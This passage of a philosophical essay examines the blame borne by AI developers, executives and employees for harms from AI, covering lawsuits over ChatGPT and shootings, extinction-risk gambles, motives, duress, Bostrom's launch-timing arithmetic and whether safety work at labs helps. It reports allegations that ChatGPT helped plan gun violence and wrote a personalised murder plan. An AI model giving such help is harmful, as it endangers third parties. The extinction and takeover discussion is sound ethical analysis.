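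As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer as an accomplice to a user's violence. Civil suits are common. By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of knowingly releasing an unsafe product (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*).

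Thirty of these were new suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. They matter here because OpenAI allegedly had information about the shooter. Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026) summarises earlier complaints, which allege that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for planning gun violence, that safety staff urged a referral to the police, and that the company's leaders closed the account instead. The user then opened another. Sam Altman has apologised that nobody alerted the police, and OpenAI says it would refer the account under its current rules.

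If the allegations are true, OpenAI's position was quite different from Twitter's in *Taamneh*, because OpenAI's staff had identified one user as a danger. That would not show that the leaders knew there would be a shooting. Most people who write about violence never commit any, and the leaders may have thought that closing the account was enough. But they would have been aware of a risk that experienced employees considered serious, so a court would have to decide whether doing no more was reasonable.

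OpenAI's main defence in the Florida State suits doesn't depend on what it knew. It argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In late November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. As a claim about blame, the argument about factual information is like saying that the burglar would have got in without the borrowed tools. It is stronger for a single fact, such as a building's opening hours, than for advice that combines many facts for someone who has revealed his purpose. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering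 her husband. If it did, OpenAI could hardly argue that she might have found the plan elsewhere.

Companies will find it harder to plead ignorance after December 2026, when 21 American prosecutors warned OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in a letter that chatbots were helping people plan shootings. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) lists the safeguards they asked for, including human review of high-risk conversations and referral of serious threats to the police. If a company received the letter and did nothing, conduct that might have been negligent before December would start to look reckless, because the company had been warned of the risk.

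### Risking everyone's life

The lawsuits concern harms that have already happened, whereas Häggström asks what a developer may do when the possible harm is the death of everyone. He has readers imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and nearly anyone would refuse.

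Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote the paper. He acknowledges three differences between the cases, and thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe from a new model. The benefits and the number of lives at stake are far larger. The driver at least asked his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

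The second difference is less one-sided than this suggests, because curing diseases matters far more than saving five minutes. But the benefits would have to be enormous to justify the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that releasing a model a year earlier would prevent all those deaths, but that a year of safety work would remove a 1% chance of killing eight billion people. The early release would save 60 million lives but cause 80 million deaths in expectation. A real model would save far fewer people, though a year's delay might also remove only part of the risk.

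The obvious reply to Häggström is that every technology imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. I don't ask my neighbours for permission before driving past their houses. Häggström accepts this, and would not object to a driver's manoeuvre with a fatal risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup>, or to a model with the same chance of ending civilisation. So there must be some limit to acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his own limit, which he calls his "Faust parameter", at 2%, arguing that many other things threaten humanity and AI might protect us from them.

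Häggström declines to give a number of his own. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms, since the same method can make it seem wrong to cross the street. He does warn against applying a number like Aaronson's to one model at a time. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is slightly less than half. An executive who says that his model adds little risk is ignoring the models that he and his rivals will release next year.

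Häggström is more cautious about consent than the taxi example suggests. In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. If everyone on Earth could veto engineering projects, none would go ahead, and the progress that made people rich would have stopped long ago. If a majority decides, some people will face the risk without having consented. Häggström concludes that the medical standard doesn't fit, but that the companies still need the consent of the public as a whole, through elections in which voters understand the issue. Even then, most of the people at risk would have no say, because they cannot vote in American elections. He also wants binding international agreements.

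Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk whom Häggström cites on consent, has suggested elsewhere that we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This explains why driving is different. My neighbours and I accept small risks from each other's cars, and we are all better off for having roads. Voters can also lower the speed limit, and insurers can compensate the injured. The residents of a poor country who will never own shares in an AI company could have a similar arrangement if they shared in the benefits of AI and had some say over its development. At present they have little say, and nobody could compensate them for extinction. So although the reply that every technology is risky shows that some risks are permissible without anyone's consent, it doesn't show that this one is.

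### "It has other uses"

Developers often say that because AI is a general-purpose tool, whoever misuses it is responsible for the harm. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody ever does harm with it, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor could. He adds that if the law made such creators liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build general tools. He would rather regulate particular uses of AI.

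The first claim is surely true. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar point with the example of a toaster, which can't design a biological weapon but can do little except make toast. A computer can do many things, and no single method will block all the harmful ones without destroying the computer's flexibility. But we ask developers only to take reasonable care, and one who can't prevent all misuse may still be able to prevent a good deal of it.

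Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find the argument intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why the fact that a technology has other uses should outweigh the fact that some are harmful. They identify six factors that explain when the argument is persuasive, and apply them to generative AI.

The court cases suggest that, among other things, the severity of the worst uses ought to matter. If only two of a system's ten million users try to make a pathogen, those two could still kill 10,000 people, so the share of harmless users is a poor guide to whether the release was reasonable.

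It also matters how easily the supplier could prevent the harm while keeping the benefits. A knife sharp enough to cut bread can also cut people, but a chatbot can refuse to help with pathogens and still help with tax returns. Such refusals will sometimes frustrate honest biologists, and a developer may take that drawback into account. The Publisher has a stronger plea in one way, since weights that anyone can alter are harder to restrict. But the Publisher could have kept the weights private, so that difficulty results from the very decision we are trying to judge.

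An AI system's wide range of uses can excuse its developer for failing to foresee a particular one, such as a new kind of fraud, but not for ignoring a danger that the developer's own tests have revealed. Similarly, selling a thousand compounds doesn't excuse a chemist when a customer misuses one she knew was a nerve agent.

Howard's worry about small developers concerns their legal liability. Protecting them from ruinous lawsuits may well be wise, but a lack of money would not make a small developer less blameworthy for publishing a model it knows to be dangerous.

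### What insiders say they believe

Some helpers have said publicly how dangerous they think the technology is. Häggström argues that the heads of the leading companies can't claim to be unaware of the risk. In 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

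After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%.

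Critics treated the admission as damning. Cal Newport called his essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In the blog post *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026), an engineer named Antonin compares Anthropic with Facebook, whose own research had found that Instagram harmed teenage girls. He writes that both companies knew, and that someone inside each had to decide whether knowing was enough.

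"Knew" is too strong a word for a 10% chance. On the ladder, someone who believes there is such a chance and carries on is reckless unless the risk is justified. Hubinger's 10% was an estimate of the danger from AI in general over ten years. According to MyJoyOnline, he said that the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about systems that improve themselves. So his estimate doesn't show that he thinks any particular release is likely to kill people, let alone that his own alignment work makes things worse. To judge his blame, we would need to know how much he thinks his work raises or lowers the risk.

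What people believe about a risk and what they say about it affect blame in different ways. Suppose three executives release the same dangerous model without a good enough reason. The first believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and says so. The second believes the same but tells reporters the model is perfectly safe. The third investigated carefully and honestly concluded that the risk was negligible. The first is more to blame than the third, because she knowingly took the risk. The second is even more to blame than the first, because he also deprived everyone else of the chance to object or protect themselves. A fourth executive, who thinks the risk is negligible because he has avoided reading about it, should be judged like the Seller.

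According to Coxon, many people in the industry are somewhat like the second executive. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, but if it is accurate, Hubinger deserves credit for his bluntness, whatever we think of his employer.

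Being honest about a risk helps only if other people can act on the warning. A taxi driver who announces a 1% chance of death and then jumps the bridge has been honest, but his passengers can't get out. People at risk from AI are slightly better off because they can press their governments to act. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the September warnings turned a niche debate into a question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. An employee who wants credit for speaking up should also be willing to support the laws that people come to want because of her warning.

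Some people who give high estimates of the risk may not have absorbed what those numbers mean, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. That might make them less aware of the risk than their place on the ladder implies. But it is a poor excuse for someone who has worked on the subject for years and was calm enough to give a percentage.

If people treat every warning as a confession, companies will teach their staff to keep quiet. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), Florida has already cited OpenAI's claims about a risk to the survival of humankind in a request for an injunction against the company. Those claims are weak evidence about a shooting in Tallahassee, since someone can fear future superintelligence without expecting today's chatbot to advise a gunman. When a company repairs a dangerous staircase after an accident, American courts don't let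 the victim's lawyers offer the repair as proof of negligence, because judges want companies to make repairs. Lawmakers could protect honest warnings about AI in the same way. Outside court, people could still learn from a protected warning what the speaker believed when she went back to work.

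## Do selfish motives excuse, aggravate or make no difference?

A researcher who admits the danger may keep working because she thinks she can reduce it, or because the pay is very good. Many people would blame her more in the second case. Others would say that nearly everyone works for money, and that we should judge her by what she did and knew.

Motive is different from intention. A person intends her ends and her means, and her motive is whatever makes her want those ends. Two engineers may both intend to finish a model by March, one because he wants a bonus and the other because she hopes the model will help find a treatment for her son. The doctrine of double effect concerns intentions, so it treats these two alike. Criminal courts also mostly ignore motive when they decide guilt. In England a man who smothers his dying wife out of pity has committed murder if he meant to kill her,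 though the judge may consider the pity when deciding how long he must spend in prison.

### Motives and acts

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a person's motive matters to how we judge him but not to whether his act is right. Someone who saves a stranger from drowning does the right thing whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward. The clergyman J. Llewelyn Davies objected that a tyrant might pull his enemy out of the sea only to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote that the tyrant's act is different because he intends the rescue as the first step in the torture. In Mill's view, a motive affects whether an act is right only if it changes what the person does.

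So whether the Publisher released the model to become famous or out of a love of open science makes no difference to whether the release was right. But motives often change what people do. An executive who wants a share of the profits and one who wants to cure diseases might choose the same launch date, then behave quite differently when a late test goes badly.

T. M. Scanlon makes a similar distinction in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, whichever of them the agent had in mind. The act's meaning, as he calls it, depends on her actual reasons and what they show about her attitude to other people. If I visit a sick aunt only because I want her to leave me her house, the visit is permissible and may cheer her up, but she would have reason to think less of me if she learned why I came. Scanlon thinks blame is a response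 to an act's meaning. On his view, the Engineer does nothing wrong by building good safeguards purely for the salary, but if she does something wrong purely for that reason, it affects how the victims may regard her.

Gardner took a stricter view of justification, on which a good reason justifies an act only if the agent acted for that reason. This is why his arms dealer could not defend himself by saying that somebody else would have made the sale. An English case from 1850, *R v Dadson*, fits this view. A constable shot and wounded a man who was running away with stolen wood. Constables could then lawfully shoot a fleeing felon, and the thief was a felon because of his earlier convictions, but the constable didn't know about them. The judges upheld the constable's conviction.

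If Gardner is right, a Publisher who cared only about fame can't justify a release by pointing to the lives it saved. Scanlon's view seems better suited to deciding what to do, because a Publisher can't tell whether a release is too dangerous by examining his motives. Gardner's view is more attractive when we judge the release afterwards, because a Publisher who never considered the benefits was merely lucky that there were any.

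### Does greed make a wrong worse?

Judges often punish a crime more heavily when the motive was greed. In England, the minimum term for a murder done for gain usually starts at 30 years, compared with 15 for a murder with no special features. German courts count greed among the features that make a killing murder instead of manslaughter.

The best explanation is probably that a greedy killer shows how little he values other people's lives. If so, his willingness to kill for so small a gain counts against him, rather than selfishness as such. Suppose two people each take a 1% risk of killing 10,000 people, one to pay for his daughter's operation and the other for a slightly larger bonus. Both do something terribly wrong, but the second needed much less to persuade him. The Seller, who wanted only the money and didn't ask about the buyer's plans, is closer to the second.

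This also explains why ordinary selfish motives add little to a person's blame. An accountant who works at the laboratory for her salary has the same motive as almost every other accountant, and it doesn't show contempt for anyone unless she knows she is helping to endanger people. We also risk counting the same fact twice. If we call a release wrong because the gain was too small to justify the danger, we have already taken the size of the gain into account. Greed can still affect how much we blame the person, but it doesn't give us another reason to call the release wrong.

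Unselfish motives can be just as bad as selfish ones. Some people favour AI systems replacing the human race, and one of them might sacrifice a great deal to publish a dangerous model. The sacrifice would show that he was sincere, but his victims would have no reason to prefer him to someone who did it for money.

### Which selfish motives?

The motives people call selfish vary widely. Money usually matters less to people the more they have, so an extra million dollars is a poor reason for a rich executive to endanger anyone. A career can matter more than the income from it, particularly to someone who has trained for ten years and can't easily do other work.

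The desire for fame is also dangerous because it can give people a motive to hurry. An investor who wants a return might accept one from a slower, safer project, but a person who wants to be remembered for building the first superintelligence gets nothing if a more careful rival builds it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei more than commercial incentives do. This is speculation about Amodei's character, and Häggström has acknowledged elsewhere that such speculation can be unfair.

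He warns more generally that high intelligence doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning, in which they believe what suits them. A selfish motive can therefore distort someone's judgment of a risk. An executive who stands to gain billions from a launch should distrust his own estimate of the risk if it is conveniently low, and he should ask someone with nothing to gain. If he doesn't, his sincere belief that the model is safe excuses him less.

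The fear of losing a job differs from the hope of getting rich because an employer can use that fear to pressure people. Someone else may hope that advanced AI will cure the disease that is killing her, or stop her parents from growing old. This is about as strong as a self-interested motive can be. If she acts for her parents, her motive isn't even selfish in the usual sense, though she is still putting a few people ahead of everyone else. Her hope also gives her a reason to be careful that people with the other motives may lack, since a dangerous system could end the lives she wants to prolong.

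Any of these motives might explain why someone helps to release a dangerous system. But as Häggström says of the executives' various incentives, explaining someone's behaviour does not automatically excuse it.

### May people put themselves first?

Act consequentialists count my interests and a stranger's equally, so they seem to require me to give away almost everything I own. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that each person has a prerogative to give extra weight to their own interests. Roughly, I may do something worse than the best act available if the resulting loss to others is no more than a certain multiple of what I would lose by doing the best act. If the multiple is 100, I may keep $1,000 when giving it away would spare other people a loss worth $50,000, but not when it would spare them a loss worth $200,000.

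The Engineer could appeal to this prerogative. We estimated that she adds eight expected deaths by accepting the job when there is a 99% chance that someone else would take it if she declined. Suppose the job matters to her a tenth as much as her life does. If she may give her own interests 100 times the weight of other people's, her interest in the job counts for as much as ten lives. That is more than the eight expected deaths, so she may take it. This is surprising because we introduced the prerogative to spare people huge sacrifices, and it permits someone to cause deaths for the sake of a good job.

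Shelly Kagan raised this objection in a 1984 article. If I may refuse to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life, it seems I may also kill a stranger to get $10,000. In each case I am $10,000 better off and the stranger is dead. Scheffler's prerogative, as he first stated it, depends only on the sizes of the losses, so it applies equally to both cases.

Lowering the multiple doesn't solve the problem. If it were low enough to forbid killing for $10,000, I would also have to spend $10,000 whenever that would save a life, and I would again be obliged to give up nearly everything.

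Another reply is that I may give my interests extra weight when I decide whether to help people, but not when I decide whether to harm them. Philosophers call this a no-harm prerogative. It blocks Kagan's example, but it relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which a consequentialist normally rejects. It also doesn't forbid harm in general. I could still kill one person to save five, because that produces the best outcome and so requires no prerogative.

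A better reply explains the exception through ownership. If my body and belongings are really mine, as Woollard argues, I have a say over my own life and money, but not over anyone else's. Killing for money takes something that belonged to the victim, unlike keeping one's own savings.

If this is right, the prerogative protects the Engineer when she declines to spend her evenings campaigning for safer AI, or refuses a badly paid job as a government inspector. It protects her much less when she builds the model. Enabling harm may fall between doing harm and allowing it, as Barry and Øverland think, so perhaps she may give her own interests a little more weight than other people's, but not 100 times as much.

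### Threats and hunger

A selfish reason that doesn't justify an act may still excuse it if the person was under enough pressure. The best-known English case began in July 1884, when the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving its crew of four in an open boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks the captain, Tom Dudley, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and very ill. The three survivors ate him, and a ship picked them up four days later.

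In *R v Dudley and Stephens* the judges held that the need to save one's own life does not justify killing an innocent person. They asked who could decide which life was worth most, and pointed out that Dudley and Stephens had chosen the weakest. The two men received death sentences, which the Crown reduced to six months in prison. We can agree with both decisions, because what the men did was wrong but few of us can be sure we would have behaved better.

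In *R v Howe* (1987) the House of Lords took an equally strict view of duress, the defence that someone acted because of another person's threats. Howe had taken part in two killings and said he was afraid of the violent man who had ordered them. The Lords held that duress is never a defence to murder, either for the killer or for someone who helps him. They overruled their 1975 decision, which had gone in favour of a man who drove IRA gunmen to a killing. Critics say the rule demands heroism. The Model Penal Code allows the defence even for murder, if a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted the threat.

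Under either rule, the threat must be one of violence. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a man who had smuggled cocaine into England said that he was heavily in debt, and that criminals had threatened to kill him and might reveal he was homosexual. The Court of Appeal held that only the threat of death or serious injury could amount to duress, but that it didn't have to be his sole reason for smuggling.

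Losing a high salary is far less serious than this. A researcher who resigns from a leading laboratory gives up a great deal of money, sometimes including unvested shares, but she can usually find other well-paid work. She can also spend six months looking for it, whereas Dudley was starving and Howe was afraid of what might happen that night.

Some employees have less choice. An engineer may depend on his job for his right to stay in the country and for the insurance that pays for his son's treatment. George, with his poor health and small children, was in a similar position. We should blame such people less for continuing work that adds slightly to a danger. It is harder to excuse one of them for certifying a model that he expects to kill thousands, because the harm he would avoid is so much smaller than the harm he would help to cause.

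Executives have an even weaker claim to be excused by pressure. English courts don't let someone plead duress if he voluntarily joined a violent gang and could have expected its members to threaten him. Similarly, the founder of an AI company who complains about competitive pressure chose to compete, and adds to the pressure on everyone else who is competing.

Someone who is dying has the best claim to be excused. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses a wrongful act if it was the only way to avert an imminent danger to the life of the person who did it, a relative or someone else close to them. It can cover killing, so it might have helped Dudley. A researcher with terminal cancer could say that she is in imminent danger. But she would have to show that releasing the AI was the only way to save her, and she doesn't know that it would. A healthy man of 40 who doesn't want to grow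 old is not in imminent danger.

### The survival gamble

Even so, a purely selfish person might find the gamble worth taking. Suppose that a man expects to live for another 40 years. He believes that superintelligence would leave him with 400 years if all goes well, and would kill everyone at once if it doesn't. If the chance of disaster is *p*, his expected remaining life after the launch is (1 − *p*) × 400 years. He breaks even when this equals the 40 years he already has:

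(1 − *p*) × 400 = 40, so *p* = 90%

A child with 70 years left has more to lose and breaks even at 82.5%.

At a 90% risk, the man gains nothing on average, and the launch causes 7.2 billion expected deaths. At 50%, he can expect 200 years, a gain of 160. If only he got the new medicine, and the other eight billion people had 40 years left on average, they would lose 20 expected years each, or 160 billion in total, so that he could gain 160. Scheffler's multiple would have to be a billion to permit this.

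In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that some people privately admit they would risk the life of every adult and child for even a small chance of immortality for themselves and their loved ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "mustache-twirling villainy".

Selfishness could also undermine safety research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept much more, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a selfish person will launch a system only if its chance of killing everyone is no more than 90%. He won't launch it at 95%, but he will if a safety researcher reduces the risk to 85%.

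### Bostrom's argument

The man could reply that if the medicine works, other people will get it too, and everyone with 40 years left will gain as much as he does. On this view he isn't sacrificing others for his own benefit, because he is making the same bet for them as for himself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction, has developed this argument in detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if we consider only people now alive. He compares developing it to having a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill you, rather than to playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will eventually die too.

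His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. In this model, launching at once increases life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If the new medicine gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then supposes that we can wait while researchers make the system safer. An average person who waits a year has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay takes five percentage points off a risk of 50%, so waiting is worthwhile. It takes only one point off a risk of 10%, which is less than the person loses by waiting. In his formula, the gain and loss from waiting are equal when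 the risk has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 50%, this takes a little over nine years.

The middle row of the table uses Bostrom's figures, and the other rows put different lifespans into his formula.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking if it's now or never | Risk at which to launch if waiting removes a tenth of it each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 48% |
| 40 | 97% | 19% |
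| 70 | 95% | 11% |

People of different ages want much the same thing if the choice is to launch now or never, but they disagree sharply if we can wait. The table probably understates this disagreement, because the formula assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year, whereas a child is very unlikely to die in the next decade. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner. He also notes that a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchild's sake, although the grandchild may want an earlier launch for the grandmother's sake.

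One of his many refinements is that extra years probably matter less to us the more of them we have, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. This makes people more cautious, but not enough to change the general picture. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing before fully deploying it, often for months or a few years. But he says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

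Several things besides Bostrom's figures affect whether an executive is right to launch. If the figures were right and nothing else mattered, an executive who launched at the best moment purely to save his own life would do the right thing, like Mill's rescuer who hopes for a reward. His motive would only affect what we thought of him.

### What the calculation leaves out

A patient decides for herself whether to have an operation. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a launch should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom has replied that we can work out how a choice would affect people without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't justify an executive launching without asking anyone.

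The calculation also measures people's interests by years of healthy life, but people care about other things too. Critics in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and may even want to live in a world they understand. Häggström suspects that an average person, asked what risk of being killed by AI she would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%.

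Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader noticed that his simplest model therefore gives the same answer for a 97% chance of killing everyone and for a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of the plan. Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. He said the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that there may be other reasons to object to killing a random part of the population. That seems right, but some of those reasons, such as the victims' right not to be killed, also apply to gambling with everyone's life.

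If 3% of people survive, they can have children and humanity may recover, but if everybody dies, there will be no future generations. Bostrom leaves those generations out because he is examining a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. One critic in the discussion compared this with the attitude of a sociopath who will kill anyone in his way. If our ancestors had thought like this, they might have gambled everything on some unlikely elixir, and we would not be here.

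The comparison with a sociopath is unfair. As another participant replied, person-affecting views are not selfish, and some people who devote their lives to helping others hold them. It isn't obvious that creating happy people is altruistic when so many existing people are suffering. Bostrom says he doesn't endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be part of the truth. Taking the future into account doesn't automatically settle the question in favour of delay either. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual argument for delay looks utilitarian but depends on other moral assumptions. For example, if the machines that replaced us could have good lives, a strict utilitarian would have to count those lives too.

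Still, giving future people a small weight is enough to change the result. Most of us think it would be a great loss if no human beings came after us, even if everyone now alive died peacefully in old age. Bostrom's calculation gives that loss no weight.

There may also be safer ways to get the same benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares mention ordinary medical research, narrow AI systems that could speed it up, and preserving people's brains after death in the hope that doctors can one day revive them. They think brain preservation gives a dying person better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. These alternatives matter even to a completely selfish person. If the man with 40 years left has a 25% chance of getting his 400 years from ordinary medicine, he can expect 130 years without superintelligence, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 90% to 67.5%.

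Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would be a reason to wait longer, and he models a sudden fall in death rates. But he observes that such progress has been slow, and that hardly anyone chooses to have their brain preserved, even though the technology may already be good enough. Critics reply that a paper so thorough about the risks of AI should also have estimated the chance that medicine will succeed without AI.

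Finally, the calculation includes only a very long life and immediate death as outcomes of a launch. Several participants in the discussion were more afraid of a third outcome, in which a few people control the AI and everyone else lives at their mercy. A long life under those conditions would not be a benefit, so a selfish gambler should worry about this outcome too, unless he expects to be one of the few in control.

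An executive who has read Bostrom may sincerely believe that he is taking the risk for everybody's sake. One test is whether he would choose the same launch date if he were much younger. On Bostrom's formula, a man with ten years left would launch at a risk of 48%, while a child with 70 years left would want to wait until the risk had fallen to 11%. If an executive with ten years left launches at 48% and says this is best for everyone, he has settled a conflict between himself and the child in his own favour, without asking her.

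## Can it be right to join or stay in order to reduce the danger?

Some people take jobs at AI companies because they are afraid of what the companies are building. They expect a company to be more careful if worried people work there, and they accept that their work will also help the company. An engineer who reasons like this says it is right for her to be there because she will do the work differently, not because someone else would have done the same work.

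### Wrong in one respect, right overall

Suppose I promise to meet you for lunch but miss it because I am driving an injured stranger to hospital. I did the right thing, but you had a claim on me, and I still owe you an apology. Lepora and Goodin think complicity can be like this. In their view, contributing to someone else's wrong is wrong in itself, but it may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

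A review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's book *On Complicity and Compromise* mentions two cases the book uses to test whether it can be right to stay involved in order to reduce harm. After the genocide of 1994, more than a million Rwandans fled to refugee camps in neighbouring countries. Men who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps, took a share of the food and prepared for more fighting. Aid workers who stayed were feeding murderers, but leaving meant abandoning hungry children. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, while other organisations stayed. In the second case, a doctor's patient is a victim of torture. Treating him may make him fit for more torture, but if she refuses, he suffers without help.

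It matters a good deal whether the prisoner wants the doctor's help. The people an AI system might kill are in a position similar to the prisoner's, but hardly anyone has asked them whether they want worried engineers to stay at the laboratories or leave.

Someone who defends complicity as the lesser evil has to show that her involvement has a real chance of reducing the harm, that she has no better alternative, and that the good is large enough relative to the harm she contributes to. Oskar Schindler is an unusually clear example. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that he deliberately ran his factory inefficiently. The Nazis got fewer munitions from it, and he protected 1,200 Jewish workers.

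An act isn't proportionate just because it does slightly more good than harm. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013) describes a bombing raid that would save 101 civilians but kill 100 others as a side effect. The raid seems wrong to most people who aren't consequentialists. 80,000 Hours has the impression that many philosophers would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, and suggests that two to five times may be enough if the harm is only a side effect.

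Suppose the Engineer moves to her laboratory's safety team. (The numbers in this example are invented.) She thinks her work there will reduce the chance that the model leads to 10,000 deaths from 2% to 1.5%, which saves 50 lives in expectation. But it will also make the model easier to sell, which speeds up the next one and causes ten deaths in expectation. The benefit is five times the harm, so she can make a reasonable case for the job. If she has overestimated her influence by a factor of five, though, she saves only ten lives and the job does no good on balance. Even if her estimate is right, the job saves only 40 lives on balance, so she should turn it down if she could save 45 by testing models for a government institute.

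She is also more likely to have overestimated the benefit than underestimated it. If she compared many jobs and chose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably high partly because of errors in its favour. This is one reason 80,000 Hours thinks it is nearly always a mistake to take a seriously harmful job for the greater good.

### Advice about AI companies

The same charity is more open to jobs at the companies that build the most capable models. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) summarises its recommendation as "it's complicated". The charity thinks such a job is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs might be extremely harmful.

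The charity favours research on alignment, work on policies for releasing models safely, and security work that protects model weights from theft. It recommends avoiding jobs that mainly speed up progress or help the company succeed, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. Most jobs at these companies are of this kind, including marketing, sales and training larger models. The company's character matters more for some jobs than for others. The charity guesses that keeping powerful models secure is useful even at an irresponsible company, but that working in communications there is not.

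80,000 Hours also tells people who take these jobs to keep friends outside the company and to be financially and psychologically ready to quit. It discloses in a footnote that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. That connection is a good reason to ask for a second opinion, though it doesn't show that the advice is bad.

One person who advised 80,000 Hours defended even jobs that make models more capable. About 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so the adviser argued that one more researcher increases the size of the field by one part in 6,000 and may learn things that let her contribute much more to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts. A share that small could also do serious harm. If the whole field creates a 10% chance of killing eight billion people,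 one researcher's share is about 133,000 expected deaths.

### Does safety work make things worse?

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the companies, argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety researchers should stay away from them. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products. Research on a dangerous ability can give colleagues ideas for building it. Managers can move a safety researcher to work she never agreed to do. And a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and win customers.

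The point about products is sometimes true. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It has helped developers control their models, but 80,000 Hours accepts that it has arguably also sped up the field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces the danger on balance, and adds that slower progress now could mean faster and more dangerous progress later, when more computing power is available. Ellen replies that AI companies' own demand for chips is one reason the supply grows.

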